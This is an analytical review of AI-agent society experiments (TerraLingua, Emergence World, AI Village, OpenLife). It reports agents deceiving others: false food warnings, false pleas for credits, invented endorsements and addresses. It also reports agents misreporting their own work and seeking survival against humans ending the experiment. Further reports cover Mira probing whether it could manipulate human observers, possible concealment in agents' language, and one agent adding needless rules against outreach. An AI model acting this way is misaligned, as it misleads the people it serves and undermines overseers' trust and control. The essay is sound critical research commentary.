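One agent left a note called FoodWarning1, which said that food was sparse to the south and recommended other routes. Its recorded reasoning was that it wanted "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse" and keep the way clear for itself. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) quotes a different explanation for a note of the same name, in which the agent hoped to collect food at (-3,-1) without competition. Both quotations state an intention to deceive, which is stronger evidence of deception than a false statement alone, since that could be a mistake. Neither account describes another agent changing course because of the note.

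Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a false warning that had much larger effects. It started as a vague caution about unknown dangers. By step 9, one version was an instruction not to approach food, and by step 35 the warning had become a claim that all food areas were fatal. Agents edited and recreated it, and some gave others energy to write more copies. The population starved even though there was plenty of food nearby.

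The same post describes a run in which rival factions overwrote one territorial marker 31 times. For about 70 steps, they mostly wrote manifestos and hardly ate or reproduced. Elsewhere, a set of cooperative rules called CollaborationStrategy01 lasted for more than 35 generations. When an agent began spreading misleading notes, other agents destroyed the notes and took energy from offenders.

The company that built the world chose which stories to tell, so we can't tell from them how often such things happen. In the starvation case, agents passed on a text, kept the changes and elaborated it over time, and they died as a result. The case still matters for the larger claim because it has most of what the researchers look for in a cumulative culture.

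### Did a culture accumulate?

The evidence is fairly good for faithful transmission, one of the three requirements for cumulative culture. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a given artifact, compared with 6% of agents outside it. The gap is partly circular, because the researchers identified communities from contacts that included exchanging artifacts and being near one another, and agents who share an area will come across the same notes. But 41% is still a large share for a short text on a grid with 2,500 cells.

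The best evidence of refinement is that the deepest lineage in a CORE run averaged 175 links, compared with 51 in INERT. INERT populations survived longer and wrote many artifacts, so they had at least as much opportunity to build long chains. Being able to read earlier texts therefore probably led agents to build on them.

The 51 links also show how long a recorded lineage can be without any reading. INERT agents could remember their own notes and hear about other agents' plans in messages, and the observer may have mistaken similar texts for related ones. The average CORE run lasted about 17 lifespans, so a chain of 175 links averages around ten per lifespan. Many of those links must join texts by the same agent or by agents who were alive together. For instance, some agents kept numbered journals, and an agent extends a lineage when it updates its own journal.

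LONG MEMORY runs reached an average maximum depth of 200 in less than half the time that CORE took. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that culture grows by moving memory into the environment rather than by giving agents more context. Agents with more history may build on earlier texts more often, even though their populations die sooner. Or the longer history may simply have given the observer more material in which to find links.

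#### Complexity and novelty

The researchers also measured the complexity of texts without the observer, by combining four properties: how rare a text's words are, how unpredictable it is to the older language model GPT-2, how deeply nested its sentences are, and how large it remains after compression. CREATIVE scored 0.73, CORE 0.68 and INERT 0.60.

The CREATIVE score can't come from culture that built up over generations, since those populations barely had a second generation. The prompt is a much simpler explanation. The comparison between CORE and INERT is fairer because the two had the same prompt about goals, but the compression measure rewards length. For a text $x$ that compresses to $|C(x)|$ bytes, it is

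$$\max\{1,\ |C(x)|-24\}$$

where the 24 roughly cancels the fixed overhead of the compressed format. Suppose that a short note compresses to 64 bytes and scores 40. A guide that pastes together five different notes might compress to 264 bytes and score 240. The guide counts as more complex whether or not it helps anyone find food.

Highly novel artifacts were rare. In CORE, about one artifact in 250 scored above 3 for novelty, and most scored 0. ABUNDANCE and ARTIFACT COST had larger shares of highly novel artifacts, around 1%, which the researchers interpret as noise because these texts led to shallower lineages. The scoring may explain part of the difference. One run's first note, "Hello, I'm alive!", received a 5 because nothing had come before it, so a short run with few artifacts can have a high share of novel ones even if its agents aren't inventive.

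#### How far to trust the observer

The lineages, novelty scores and behaviour tags depend on the AI Anthropologist's judgement. The researchers say they compared its analyses with human assessments, but they don't report the results.

Other work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had a language model label acts of deception in 48 logs of agents playing a game with hidden imposters. The model's agreement with humans was 0.709 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.792 between two humans. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on identifying 121 features of rituals in 567 excerpts from anthropologists' writing. The models fell well short of the accuracy needed for reliable automatic annotation, and they had particular trouble with long texts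 and with features that come in degrees.

The AI Anthropologist's tags for theft or deception resemble the first task and may well be accurate. Its novelty scores are closer to the second, since it must rate each text on a graded scale after reading a very long list of earlier ones. Averaging five scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct a bias that all five share.

#### Five runs and one model

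Five runs are enough to show that CREATIVE populations died sooner than CORE ones, because the gap is so large, but too few to confirm most of the smaller differences. An average of 1,671 steps could come from two runs that reached the 3,000-step limit and three that ended at step 785, so an average can be far from the length of a typical run. Luck matters a great deal in a small population, because a few missed meals or births early on can wipe it out.

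The DeepSeek model used in all the reported experiments is also weak by late-2026 standards. The epigraph of *TerraLingua*, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember", comes instead from an agent that ran on the stronger GPT-5.1. Stronger agents might cope with longer histories or notice that a warning about deadly food is false, and either could change the ranking of the conditions.

TerraLingua's harsh rules may not be necessary for texts to evolve. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a way to send messages and a shared store of text that steadily decayed. The agents had minimal prompts and kept no context between turns. They cooperated, developed ways to manage the store, and produced complex texts that changed over time. The decay forced the agents to keep rewriting any text that was to last, which may partly serve the same role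 as death and hunger in TerraLingua.

No experiment tested whether the changes that lasted were helpful. The researchers could have given new populations a late survival guide, an early one or none, and compared how much food each found. The runs support the claim that agents that can read old texts extend and combine them more than agents that can't, but nobody has shown that the later texts are better.

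### The public world

In July 2026 the lab opened a version to the public. Anyone with an API key, which gives a program access to an online service, can now define an agent's name, personality and role and release it into a world that already contains other agents' texts. The lab says that no human can enter as an agent, but humans shape the agents from the start. The first story in Cognizant AI Lab's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) is about an agent named bad_troll that robbed a newborn of 20 units of energy and boasted about it in a note.

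Other developments are harder to trace to a human. Descendants of one agent, which had a name but no personality instructions, wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. The researchers planted a joke scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A rival faction then destroyed almost all of them. A human also added the *Rubaiyat* of Omar Khayyam, which only five agents read.

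Without a control condition, it is unclear whether a second world would also fill up with poetry, or how much the founder's name contributed. The spread of one text, a creed, is easier to explain. It appeared in 587 artifacts by 128 agents in seven family lines, and it included an instruction to copy it into every artifact the reader made. That instruction is enough to explain its spread, regardless of the creed's other content.

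## Emergence World, five simulated towns run by different models

All of TerraLingua's reported runs used one model, so they can't show how much the agents' behaviour depended on the model. In *Emergence World*, the New York company Emergence AI tested this by running five copies of a simulated town for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The company published its results in May 2026, and the crime figures soon made headlines.

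### How the towns worked

Every town had the same ten residents, with the same names and jobs. For example, Kade was a risk researcher, Flora managed resources, and Lovely preserved the community's history. Each town had more than 40 locations and followed New York's time and weather. Many of the roughly 120 tools worked only in certain places, so an agent had to go to the library to do research. For each agent, the scaffold kept a log of events, a diary, and a record of relationships.

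Each agent constantly lost energy and died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. At regular intervals, the agents presented their achievements and voted on who deserved more credits. They could also give credits to each other or steal up to ten at a time.

A proposal passed if 70% of the agents supported it, so in a full town its author needed six others to support it. A separate language-model agent, which the residents couldn't see, then carried out the decision. It could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete a resident.

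The crime totals below come from the company's announcement of *Emergence World*, and the last two columns come from its paper. A false plea is a message in which an agent begged for credits while the ledger showed it still had some.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | New constitutional articles | Confirmed false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
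| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run, 98% of their 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp, but the voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically on its sixth vote in favour, so if six supporters voted first, it could pass before three opponents had voted. The Gemini town had the same rule but an approval rate between 55% and 85%, so the Claude agents probably did agree more.

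In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back at once. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* divides the town's 183 crimes into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. The assaults can't have killed anyone directly, because agents died only when they ran out of energy or the town voted to delete them. The thefts may have caused some victims to run out of energy. But at least one agent there, Mira, had enough money to recharge and never did. It announced that it was dying and begged for a credit while holding about 15. Emergence AI counts this as deception, but Mira may simply have failed to use the credits it had.

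The GPT-5 Mini agents also neglected to keep themselves alive. They cast no votes and rarely explored the town, so their low crime count probably reflects inactivity more than respect for the law.

### Mira and Flora

The best-known episode involves two agents, Mira and Flora, who fell in love and burned down buildings, and it ended with a vote for self-deletion. The pair lived in the mixed town, where both ran on Gemini, and Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the company also placed the episode there. Malwarebytes lists the self-deletion among the Gemini town's incidents, but all ten agents in that town survived. Every town had a Mira and a Flora, which may explain why the reports disagree.

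Mira and Flora declared themselves romantic partners, became disillusioned with the town's government, and set fire to the town hall, a seaside pier and an office tower. The paper's table of offences lists 53 arsons for the pair, although another passage attributes 56 to Flora alone. After their relationship and the town's government broke down, Mira voted to delete Flora and itself. It cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

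The company called this the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself. The designers had already built in each element of the event. "Romantic partner" was one of 20 relationship labels, the prompt urged agents to kiss and flirt, and deletion was an ordinary result of a vote. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which sounds like an invitation to play a role. Nobody told Mira to combine these elements as it did, and its conflicts with other agents probably contributed. But its training data must contain many stories about doomed couples, and a diary entry can't show whether the agent had a motive or was writing a fitting end to such a story.

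Emergence AI also reports that Mira began testing whether its public posts could manipulate the humans watching, and the company says it did not explicitly program this awareness of the simulation's limits. However, extending the experiments from agents to humans was a fairly small step, because Mira's job in every town was to run social experiments and influence behaviour, and its prompt mentioned secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond".

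### What counted as a crime

The company counted successful punches, thefts and arsons, and left out failed attempts. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's table of individual offenders adds up to 237, even though it seems to include at least one act of intimidation. A language model that classified every action found 600 violations there, but it also counted attempts, lies and agents' later mentions of what they had done. The paper explains why the classifier's count is higher, but not why the other two differ.

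The agents also received conflicting guidance about violence. Each had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, alongside hugging and writing good blog posts. The prompt also described physical violence as criminal. According to the paper, the constitution also contained the prohibitions, but none of the five founding articles printed in the paper mentions violence, theft or arson.

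Emergence AI says it included the harmful tools to create moral dilemmas. That is reasonable for comparing models, since every agent had the same tools and the Claude agents in their own town resisted using them. The totals are a poor guide to how often agents would cause harm elsewhere, because few employers would give an agent a tool for punching others and suggest using it to gain influence.

The crime totals exclude lying, although the announcement lists deception among the forbidden acts. When the company checked suspicious messages against its records, the Claude town had the most confirmed lies, with 29 messages from about six episodes. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it a credit. The company counted each message separately, so one lie told to five agents counted as five. Another 11 of the 29 messages came from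 declared experiments in which Claude agents spread false claims to see who would believe them.

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports the Claude town's zero crimes without this qualification. The headline is still fair, since a handful of lies about money is minor compared with 683 crimes, but the town was less law-abiding than readers would assume from the zero. The comparison of lies between towns is also unreliable, because the model that searched for them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as the Gemini town's agents and may have overlooked some of theirs.

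Agents talked about wrongdoing far more often than they carried it out. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the company could confirm only two vote deals and no completed bribes.

### Did the other agents corrupt Claude?

The announcement's most important claim for AI safety is that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft when they lived with other models in the mixed town. Emergence AI calls this normative drift and concludes that safety is a property of a whole population of agents, as well as of each model. The table shows the share of actions that were violations.

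| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure comes from a dispute between Kade, a Claude agent, and Flora. By day 10, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none in about 4,000.

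Retaliation explains this at least as well as a learned norm. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so that run can't show how Kade would have responded to arson there. An agent that had learned to treat theft as normal would probably also have stolen from neighbours who hadn't harmed it. The episode shows that a model's record among peaceful agents may not predict its behaviour under attack. This matters to anyone deploying agents alongside strangers' agents, but it is a much weaker finding than contagion.

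A better test would place a Claude agent in many towns with scripted neighbours. In some towns the neighbours would attack the agent, in others they would attack only each other, and in the rest they would be peaceful. If the agent stole only after being attacked, it would be retaliating. If it began stealing after only watching others steal, that would be good evidence that it had learned a norm. Moving it to a peaceful town afterwards would show whether the habit lasted.

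Experiments should also rotate the models through the different roles. In the mixed town, 7.8% of Flora's actions were violations, compared with 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's, though all three ran on Gemini. Flora and Mira together committed 91% of the town's violations. Because agents on the same model vary so much, an average over two or three of them is weak evidence about the model.

This also weakens the most striking result in the table, the fall in Grok's violations. Emergence AI suggests that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. Elsewhere, it contradicts this by praising the Claude pair for continuing their research among a "high-violation majority", a description that can't be right if two agents caused nearly all the trouble. The fall could also have other causes. Grok played only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and the rate for its own town comes from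 four days in which the whole population was dying. The paper also lists a non-reasoning version of Grok for the Grok town but omits that label for the mixed town, perhaps only as shorthand.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The announcement gives the simpler explanation that seven agents had died, while the paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint.

### What the residents made

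In 15 days, the five towns added two tools to the 120 or so they started with. The Claude town added a scanner, which agents used six times, and the mixed town added an auditing tool, which agents used three times. Adding a tool was slow because it required a vote, working code and a review, but the Claude agents passed 32 constitutional articles in the same period.

The best evidence of cumulative work is a blog post by Lovely in the mixed town. In it, Lovely analysed 2,110 recorded actions, related agents' aggression to their scientific output, made four predictions with probabilities, and cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade. Lovely also placed 47 bricks in a monument to dead agents. Emergence AI describes the two agents' work as a self-organised research programme. The prompt had called science the town's richest calling and told Lovely to preserve shared history,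 so these activities are unsurprising. The citations are more interesting because they show an agent using other agents' work. But the company didn't adopt the post's numerical claims, and the paper doesn't report whether the predictions came true.

Another project began with a mistake in the town's records. Agents in the mixed town proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Kade and Lovely published a welcome letter anyway. The company's later search for misinformation counted a claim about Lux as the invention of a nonexistent agent, though whoever made the claim may have relied on the town hall's record.

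### How far the results reach

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" and reports one representative run of each. It says the overall pattern was consistent but gives neither the number of runs nor their separate results. TerraLingua had only five runs per condition, but it reported averages. From a single run, readers can't tell whether a typical Gemini town has 683 crimes or half as many, or whether a Claude agent usually commits any in a mixed town. The largest contrasts, such as the one between the Claude and Grok towns, are less likely to be due to chance.

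The results aren't a ranking of the four companies either, as Emergence AI acknowledges. Running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, so it chose cheaper models over each company's best. It says the models are matched by cost tier, but Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above Haiku, while GPT-5 Mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. The prompt also told each agent which model it ran on, which might have encouraged it to match that model's reputation.

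Some of the announcement's broader conclusions don't fit the data. It says that agent societies either coordinate fully or collapse suddenly, but crime in the Gemini town rose at a nearly steady rate for 15 days and nobody died. It also cites the Gemini town, which had the richest ideas and the most violence, as evidence of a fundamental trade-off between creativity and stability. But this is only one town, and the Claude agents published almost as many posts as the Gemini agents (249 compared with 281) without any violence.

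Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, doesn't consider the results a direct forecast of the real world, according to Avaz. But Nitta also told Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails would keep such systems predictable. He wants a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish what a system can and can't do. Emergence AI sells agents and coordination systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that a model alone is not enough.

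The towns illustrate part of Nitta's argument. The scaffold blocked agents from using tools in the wrong place, no matter what they wrote, and a town without an arson tool would have had no fires. But the company didn't compare towns with stricter and looser controls. Restricting tools also wouldn't have stopped the Claude agents from lying about their credits, which they did in ordinary messages.

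Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* cites research arguing that long, detailed environments are the best way to learn how groups of agents will behave in real workplaces. This gives some outside support for building such towns, but it doesn't validate Emergence AI's conclusions from these five.

### The second experiment

In September 2026 the company released Emergence World 2, which ran seven towns for 16 days and included deliberate shocks such as phishing attacks. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to delete another agent. When they believed that humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive.

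According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the town with only Grok agents again ended on the fourth day, after the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This makes it less likely that the first Grok collapse was due to chance, although the same company ran both experiments.

The report also describes changes in language. Agents on GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and used a lot of jargon. Nitta sees clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent. But the prompt in the first experiment warned agents that they would lose energy and influence through empty talk. If the second experiment kept that warning, agents had a practical reason to keep messages short. It would be better evidence of concealment if agents wrote more obscurely when they thought humans were reading.

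No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. *Emergence World* announces the release of prompts and anonymised logs for the five reported runs, but in June its code repository still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". Logs from the unreported runs would be at least as useful, because they could show whether other Claude agents in mixed towns also began stealing, and whether anyone had attacked them first.

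## AI Village and OpenLife, agents at work on the open internet

Unlike the agents in Emergence World, which acted inside a simulation, those in the AI Village use ordinary computers on the open internet, where they encounter broken web forms, tests designed to keep bots out, and strangers who answer their emails. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the Village on weekdays since April 2025 and gives the agents goals such as raising money or organising an event. OpenLife, a smaller Japanese project whose first results run to June 2026, assigns its agents no goals but gives them a budget, and they are designed to die if they spend it all.

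### How the Village works

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account and access to a group chat. Each prompt contains the agent's memory file, the recent chat, the agent's latest actions and some facts about its situation. The model chooses one action at a time, such as clicking a point on the screen or posting a message, and the next prompt includes a screenshot of the result.

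After 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down everything it wants to remember, adds this note to the agent's memory file and clears the rest. When the file gets too long, the agent has to shorten it, so after a few months most of what it knows about its past is a summary of earlier summaries. A search tool can answer questions about past dates from the chat transcript, but an agent will use it only if it suspects something is missing.

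Rewriting can also change the meaning of a note. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on some discussion threads were only talking to themselves, and made a list of those threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it rewrote the list as a defence against "context collapse within the simulation". No other agent was involved, so an agent can introduce an error just by summarising its own notes.

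### What the agents achieved

The first four agents ran for two hours a day. As Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap*, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. AI Digest then added agents as new models came out. The 2025 figures below come from Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Results |
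|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | About $2,000 for charity, an event with 23 guests, $200 in merchandise sales |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 39 participants in an experiment |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 98 subscribers to one agent's newsletter in a week |
| January–June 2026 | Over 15 by June | 4 | $510 for charity |

By August 2026 the Village had 27 agents, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, plus 11 in a side village open to humans. Asterisk reports that the 27 now run for eight hours a day.

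Humans contributed a good deal to the early results. The agents wrote an interactive story for the event, made the slides and the sign-up form, and promoted the event on Twitter. But AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how they spent weeks searching for a venue with a budget that o3, an OpenAI model, had made up. The staff finally told the agents to pick a park, and a human volunteer read the story aloud. Any visitor could write in the group chat then, and visitors sometimes explained websites to the agents and sometimes distracted them.

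AI Digest closed the chat to visitors during the merchandise contest, so the later results reflect more of the agents' own work, although Village viewers were often their customers and readers. Some of the numbers also make the work look better than it was. For example, the experiment needed 126 participants, but the agents forgot to include the difference between conditions that they wanted to test.

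These results probably didn't need a group. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, a single agent given one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole Village. Working as a group helped most clearly in a contest to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the ones that switched scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff repeated the contest without the shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried.

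### A scavenger hunt becomes a data platform

In August 2025 the staff told the agents that they could soon ask humans for help in the physical world, and invited ideas. In Asterisk's account, Claude Opus 4 suggested a global artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a story passed between continents and a schedule covering 24 time zones. They called each other's suggestions "brilliant", and o3 began a flowchart for handling the data. AI Digest's *Holiday*, a summary written by a language model, instead credits o3 with the hunt and says a simple photo challenge grew into the project on the second day.

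The agents called their project the Global Data Mosaic. o3 made an online form to collect photos and readings of temperature, noise and air quality, but no other agent could open it. The others tested four different links. Meanwhile, they wrote processing code and designed dashboards, although nobody had submitted any data. A human found the correct link on the third day, but most of the agents then couldn't type in the form. They had announced that the project would launch on 20 August, but the staff gave them a new goal on the 18th.

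During the same three days, Gemini asked a human for a photo of their surroundings and received a picture of a garden, which was almost all the original photo challenge required.

This could happen without any agent believing anything false. A global hunt needs locations, which need records, which have to be stored somewhere. Once an idea was in the chat or a planning document, the next agent treated it as a requirement and added whatever the idea seemed to need. Removing a feature would have meant asking what the project was for, and no agent had that job. The staff hadn't given the project a purpose either, since the official goal that week was for the agents to do as they pleased, so this episode alone is weak evidence about how agents handle assigned work.

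Other cases suggest the habit is more general. Asterisk describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents had to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. In the Village's 2026 fundraiser, agents put more work into showing donors that the links were genuine than into finding donors.

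### A rejection becomes an endorsement

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Asterisk and Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* together give the following sequence.

1. Heifer International, a charity, declined in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
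2. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".
3. The supposed validation went into memory as something to include in all future emails.
4. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had tested the site's loading speed, which o3 had done. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 that it was "deploying globally".
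5. By the end, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

The false claim entered the group at the second step, as one agent's interpretation of an email that the others had not seen. Opus 4.1 was in the best position to correct it, because it had received and understood its own rejection from Heifer. Tekofsky found the rejection and the claim of social proof in the same memory file, which the scaffold included in every prompt, so in this case summarising had not removed the correct information. Opus 4.1 never compared the two entries, and the false claim was more useful in a sales email than the rejection.

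Shared memory explains why all the agents cited Heifer, but not why they exaggerated. A few weeks later, they promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists, this time without a false report from Sonnet 4.5 to start them off. After five to ten emails, most of the Claude agents were making things up again, including teachers who used the game in class and testimonials from players. Individual agents seem prone to making up endorsements, and in the Heifer case shared memory led them all to repeat the same one.

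The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects, and most contained false statements. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Tekofsky saw no stated intention to deceive in these cases, but a later review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases where an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. In December the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, and Willison describes one recipient's anger. Agents now need staff approval before contacting strangers.

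### A contact list that never existed

While the agents were planning their event in 2025, o3 announced that they had a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. The list did not exist. Sonnet took the message as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", which made o3's claim seem to be true.

All four agents searched for the list for four days, or about eight hours of running time at two hours a day. Visitors repeatedly told them that it had never existed. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), o3 reported hashes, fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its inbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Adam Binksmith, the Village's director, also had to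 tell the agents that they had not lost any responses to their sign-up form. He explained that one of them had probably hallucinated the responses and that all of them had then recorded this in memory.

The agents eventually gave up the search, but corrections don't always work. Asterisk describes agents spending a day looking for an invented document, possibly a different one. When humans told them it did not exist, they interpreted this as gaslighting. Opus 4.5 later wrote in a village history that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", though the collective experience recorded in the logs was only of searching for the document.

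The design of the memory makes such errors hard to remove. A false entry in an agent's memory file is included in every prompt, while a human's correction appears in the chat once and soon drops out of view. Each agent also keeps its own file, so if one agent deletes the entry, another can reintroduce it the next day. The longer the agents search, the more records they have that mention the missing document. In controlled experiments that Asterisk also cites, agents adopted a false memory after a group discussion.

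An agent can also misrecord a correction. Kozobarich, who wrote the Asterisk article, has watched the Village for many hours as an outsider. Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes Binksmith telling the agents that most of the bugs they report are their own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro asked a human to reproduce the bugs, and the human couldn't. It then recorded the right conclusion in its memory, but credited itself with disproving the bugs and left Binksmith out.

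The agents also wrote handover notes, guides and histories to help themselves remember. Unlike TerraLingua's agents, they had to choose to open these documents, and they rarely did.

### What newer models changed

Tekofsky's retrospective reports that agents improved greatly during 2025. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 did not make up phones or budgets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that had led Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a plea for help. Opus 4.5 worked almost twice as fast as Sonnet 3.7. It played 15 matches in a chess tournament while Sonnet played 8, and made 18 exhibits for an online museum while Sonnet made 8.

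Better models are the most likely explanation for much of this, but the staff also changed the prompts and tools, and they removed o3 after it had given false information for months. Since o3 was the main source of the group's shared errors, removing it would have reduced them on its own.

Newer agents could still convince each other of falsehoods. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes one case, which began when Davis commented on Opus 4.5's blog and Opus 4.5 replied. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own blog by mistake and confidently announced that it didn't exist. Opus 4.5 was the stronger model, but it had no memory of replying, so it couldn't contradict Sonnet 4.5 from memory. It went to check, misread the website and concluded that it had only imagined the reply. It published an essay about this supposed hallucination, and a reader had to tell it that the reply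 was real.

In 2026 the agents corrected some of their false beliefs. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a news site written by one of the agents, reports that the whole Village believed only administrators could publish a website from a shared repository. Opus 4.6 found that this was wrong, published the site and spent hours correcting the group's handbook. In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced that an adversary had sabotaged its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the other agents persuaded it to run network tests, after which it withdrew the claim. The year before, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, humans had to repair its computer and persuade it to change its mind.

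Both beliefs were easy to test. An agent can publish a site and see that it works, but no search can prove that a file like the contact list never existed. The evidence of progress would be stronger if newer agents gave up a false belief that they couldn't check in a few minutes. Their memories are still unreliable in other ways. Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" with 44,363 rooms, many of them distorted or missing, and an agent on GPT-5.6 filled its memory with its own rules against contacting anyone, even though its goal was outreach.

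Money raised is a poor measure of the improvement. The 2026 fundraiser brought in $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited human audience, since human viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. The agents also promoted the campaign mostly to other AI agents.

#### What the record can establish

Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show that an agent can do something but not how often it would or why. Each model has only one lasting copy in the Village, with one memory. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro saved notes about repeated errors to its memory and may have come to expect more of them. A copy without those notes might have blamed its own misclicks.

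AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* is a very good record for tracing how an error spread. It contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use, 165,000 memory entries and a dated list of changes to the scaffold. AI Digest warns that agents misreport what they did, so researchers should check the agents' statements against the screenshots. Researchers could use the dataset to find the first mention of a false claim and the day each agent copied it. To show that a memory entry containing the claim caused an agent's later behaviour, they would also have to restart the agents from that day, with the entry in some runs and without it in others.

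### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) studied what agents would do without an assigned task. They work on artificial life, a field that builds systems with some of the properties of living things, and they focused on acting to stay in existence. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They could browse the web, write code, post publicly and receive payments. A timer woke each agent even when nobody had written to it. Every call to the model used some of the budget, and running out counted as death.

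The agents' memory also differed from the Village's. The software stored short statements in a network, and a language model judged how strongly any two were related and in what way, for example as cause and effect. After ten weeks, the network of an agent called sami had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. In a twelve-question test, an AI judge rated the relevance of answers based on the network at 2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.36 when the model read an index of the whole memory. That difference could easily be chance. The network used far fewer tokens, 721 per question instead of 20,226, but the index gave more complete answers. The test didn't check for false statements in memory, which were the main problem in the Village.

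#### Earning a living

The agents started with $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid them a $15 daily allowance, so the threat of death was weaker than the design suggests. Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' low earnings on their limited ability to direct their own work and on the few ways software can earn money, or even open an account, on the internet.

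The first outside income came in mid-June. Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5. Nobody had assigned the book, so the sale shows an agent finding a way to earn money by itself, though the $5 covered a third of one day's allowance.

#### Spontaneous activity

Masumori and colleagues counted a message on Discord, the agents' chat service, as a reaction if someone else had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Almost all messages were reactions at first, but the share of spontaneous messages rose steeply after late April and stayed high.

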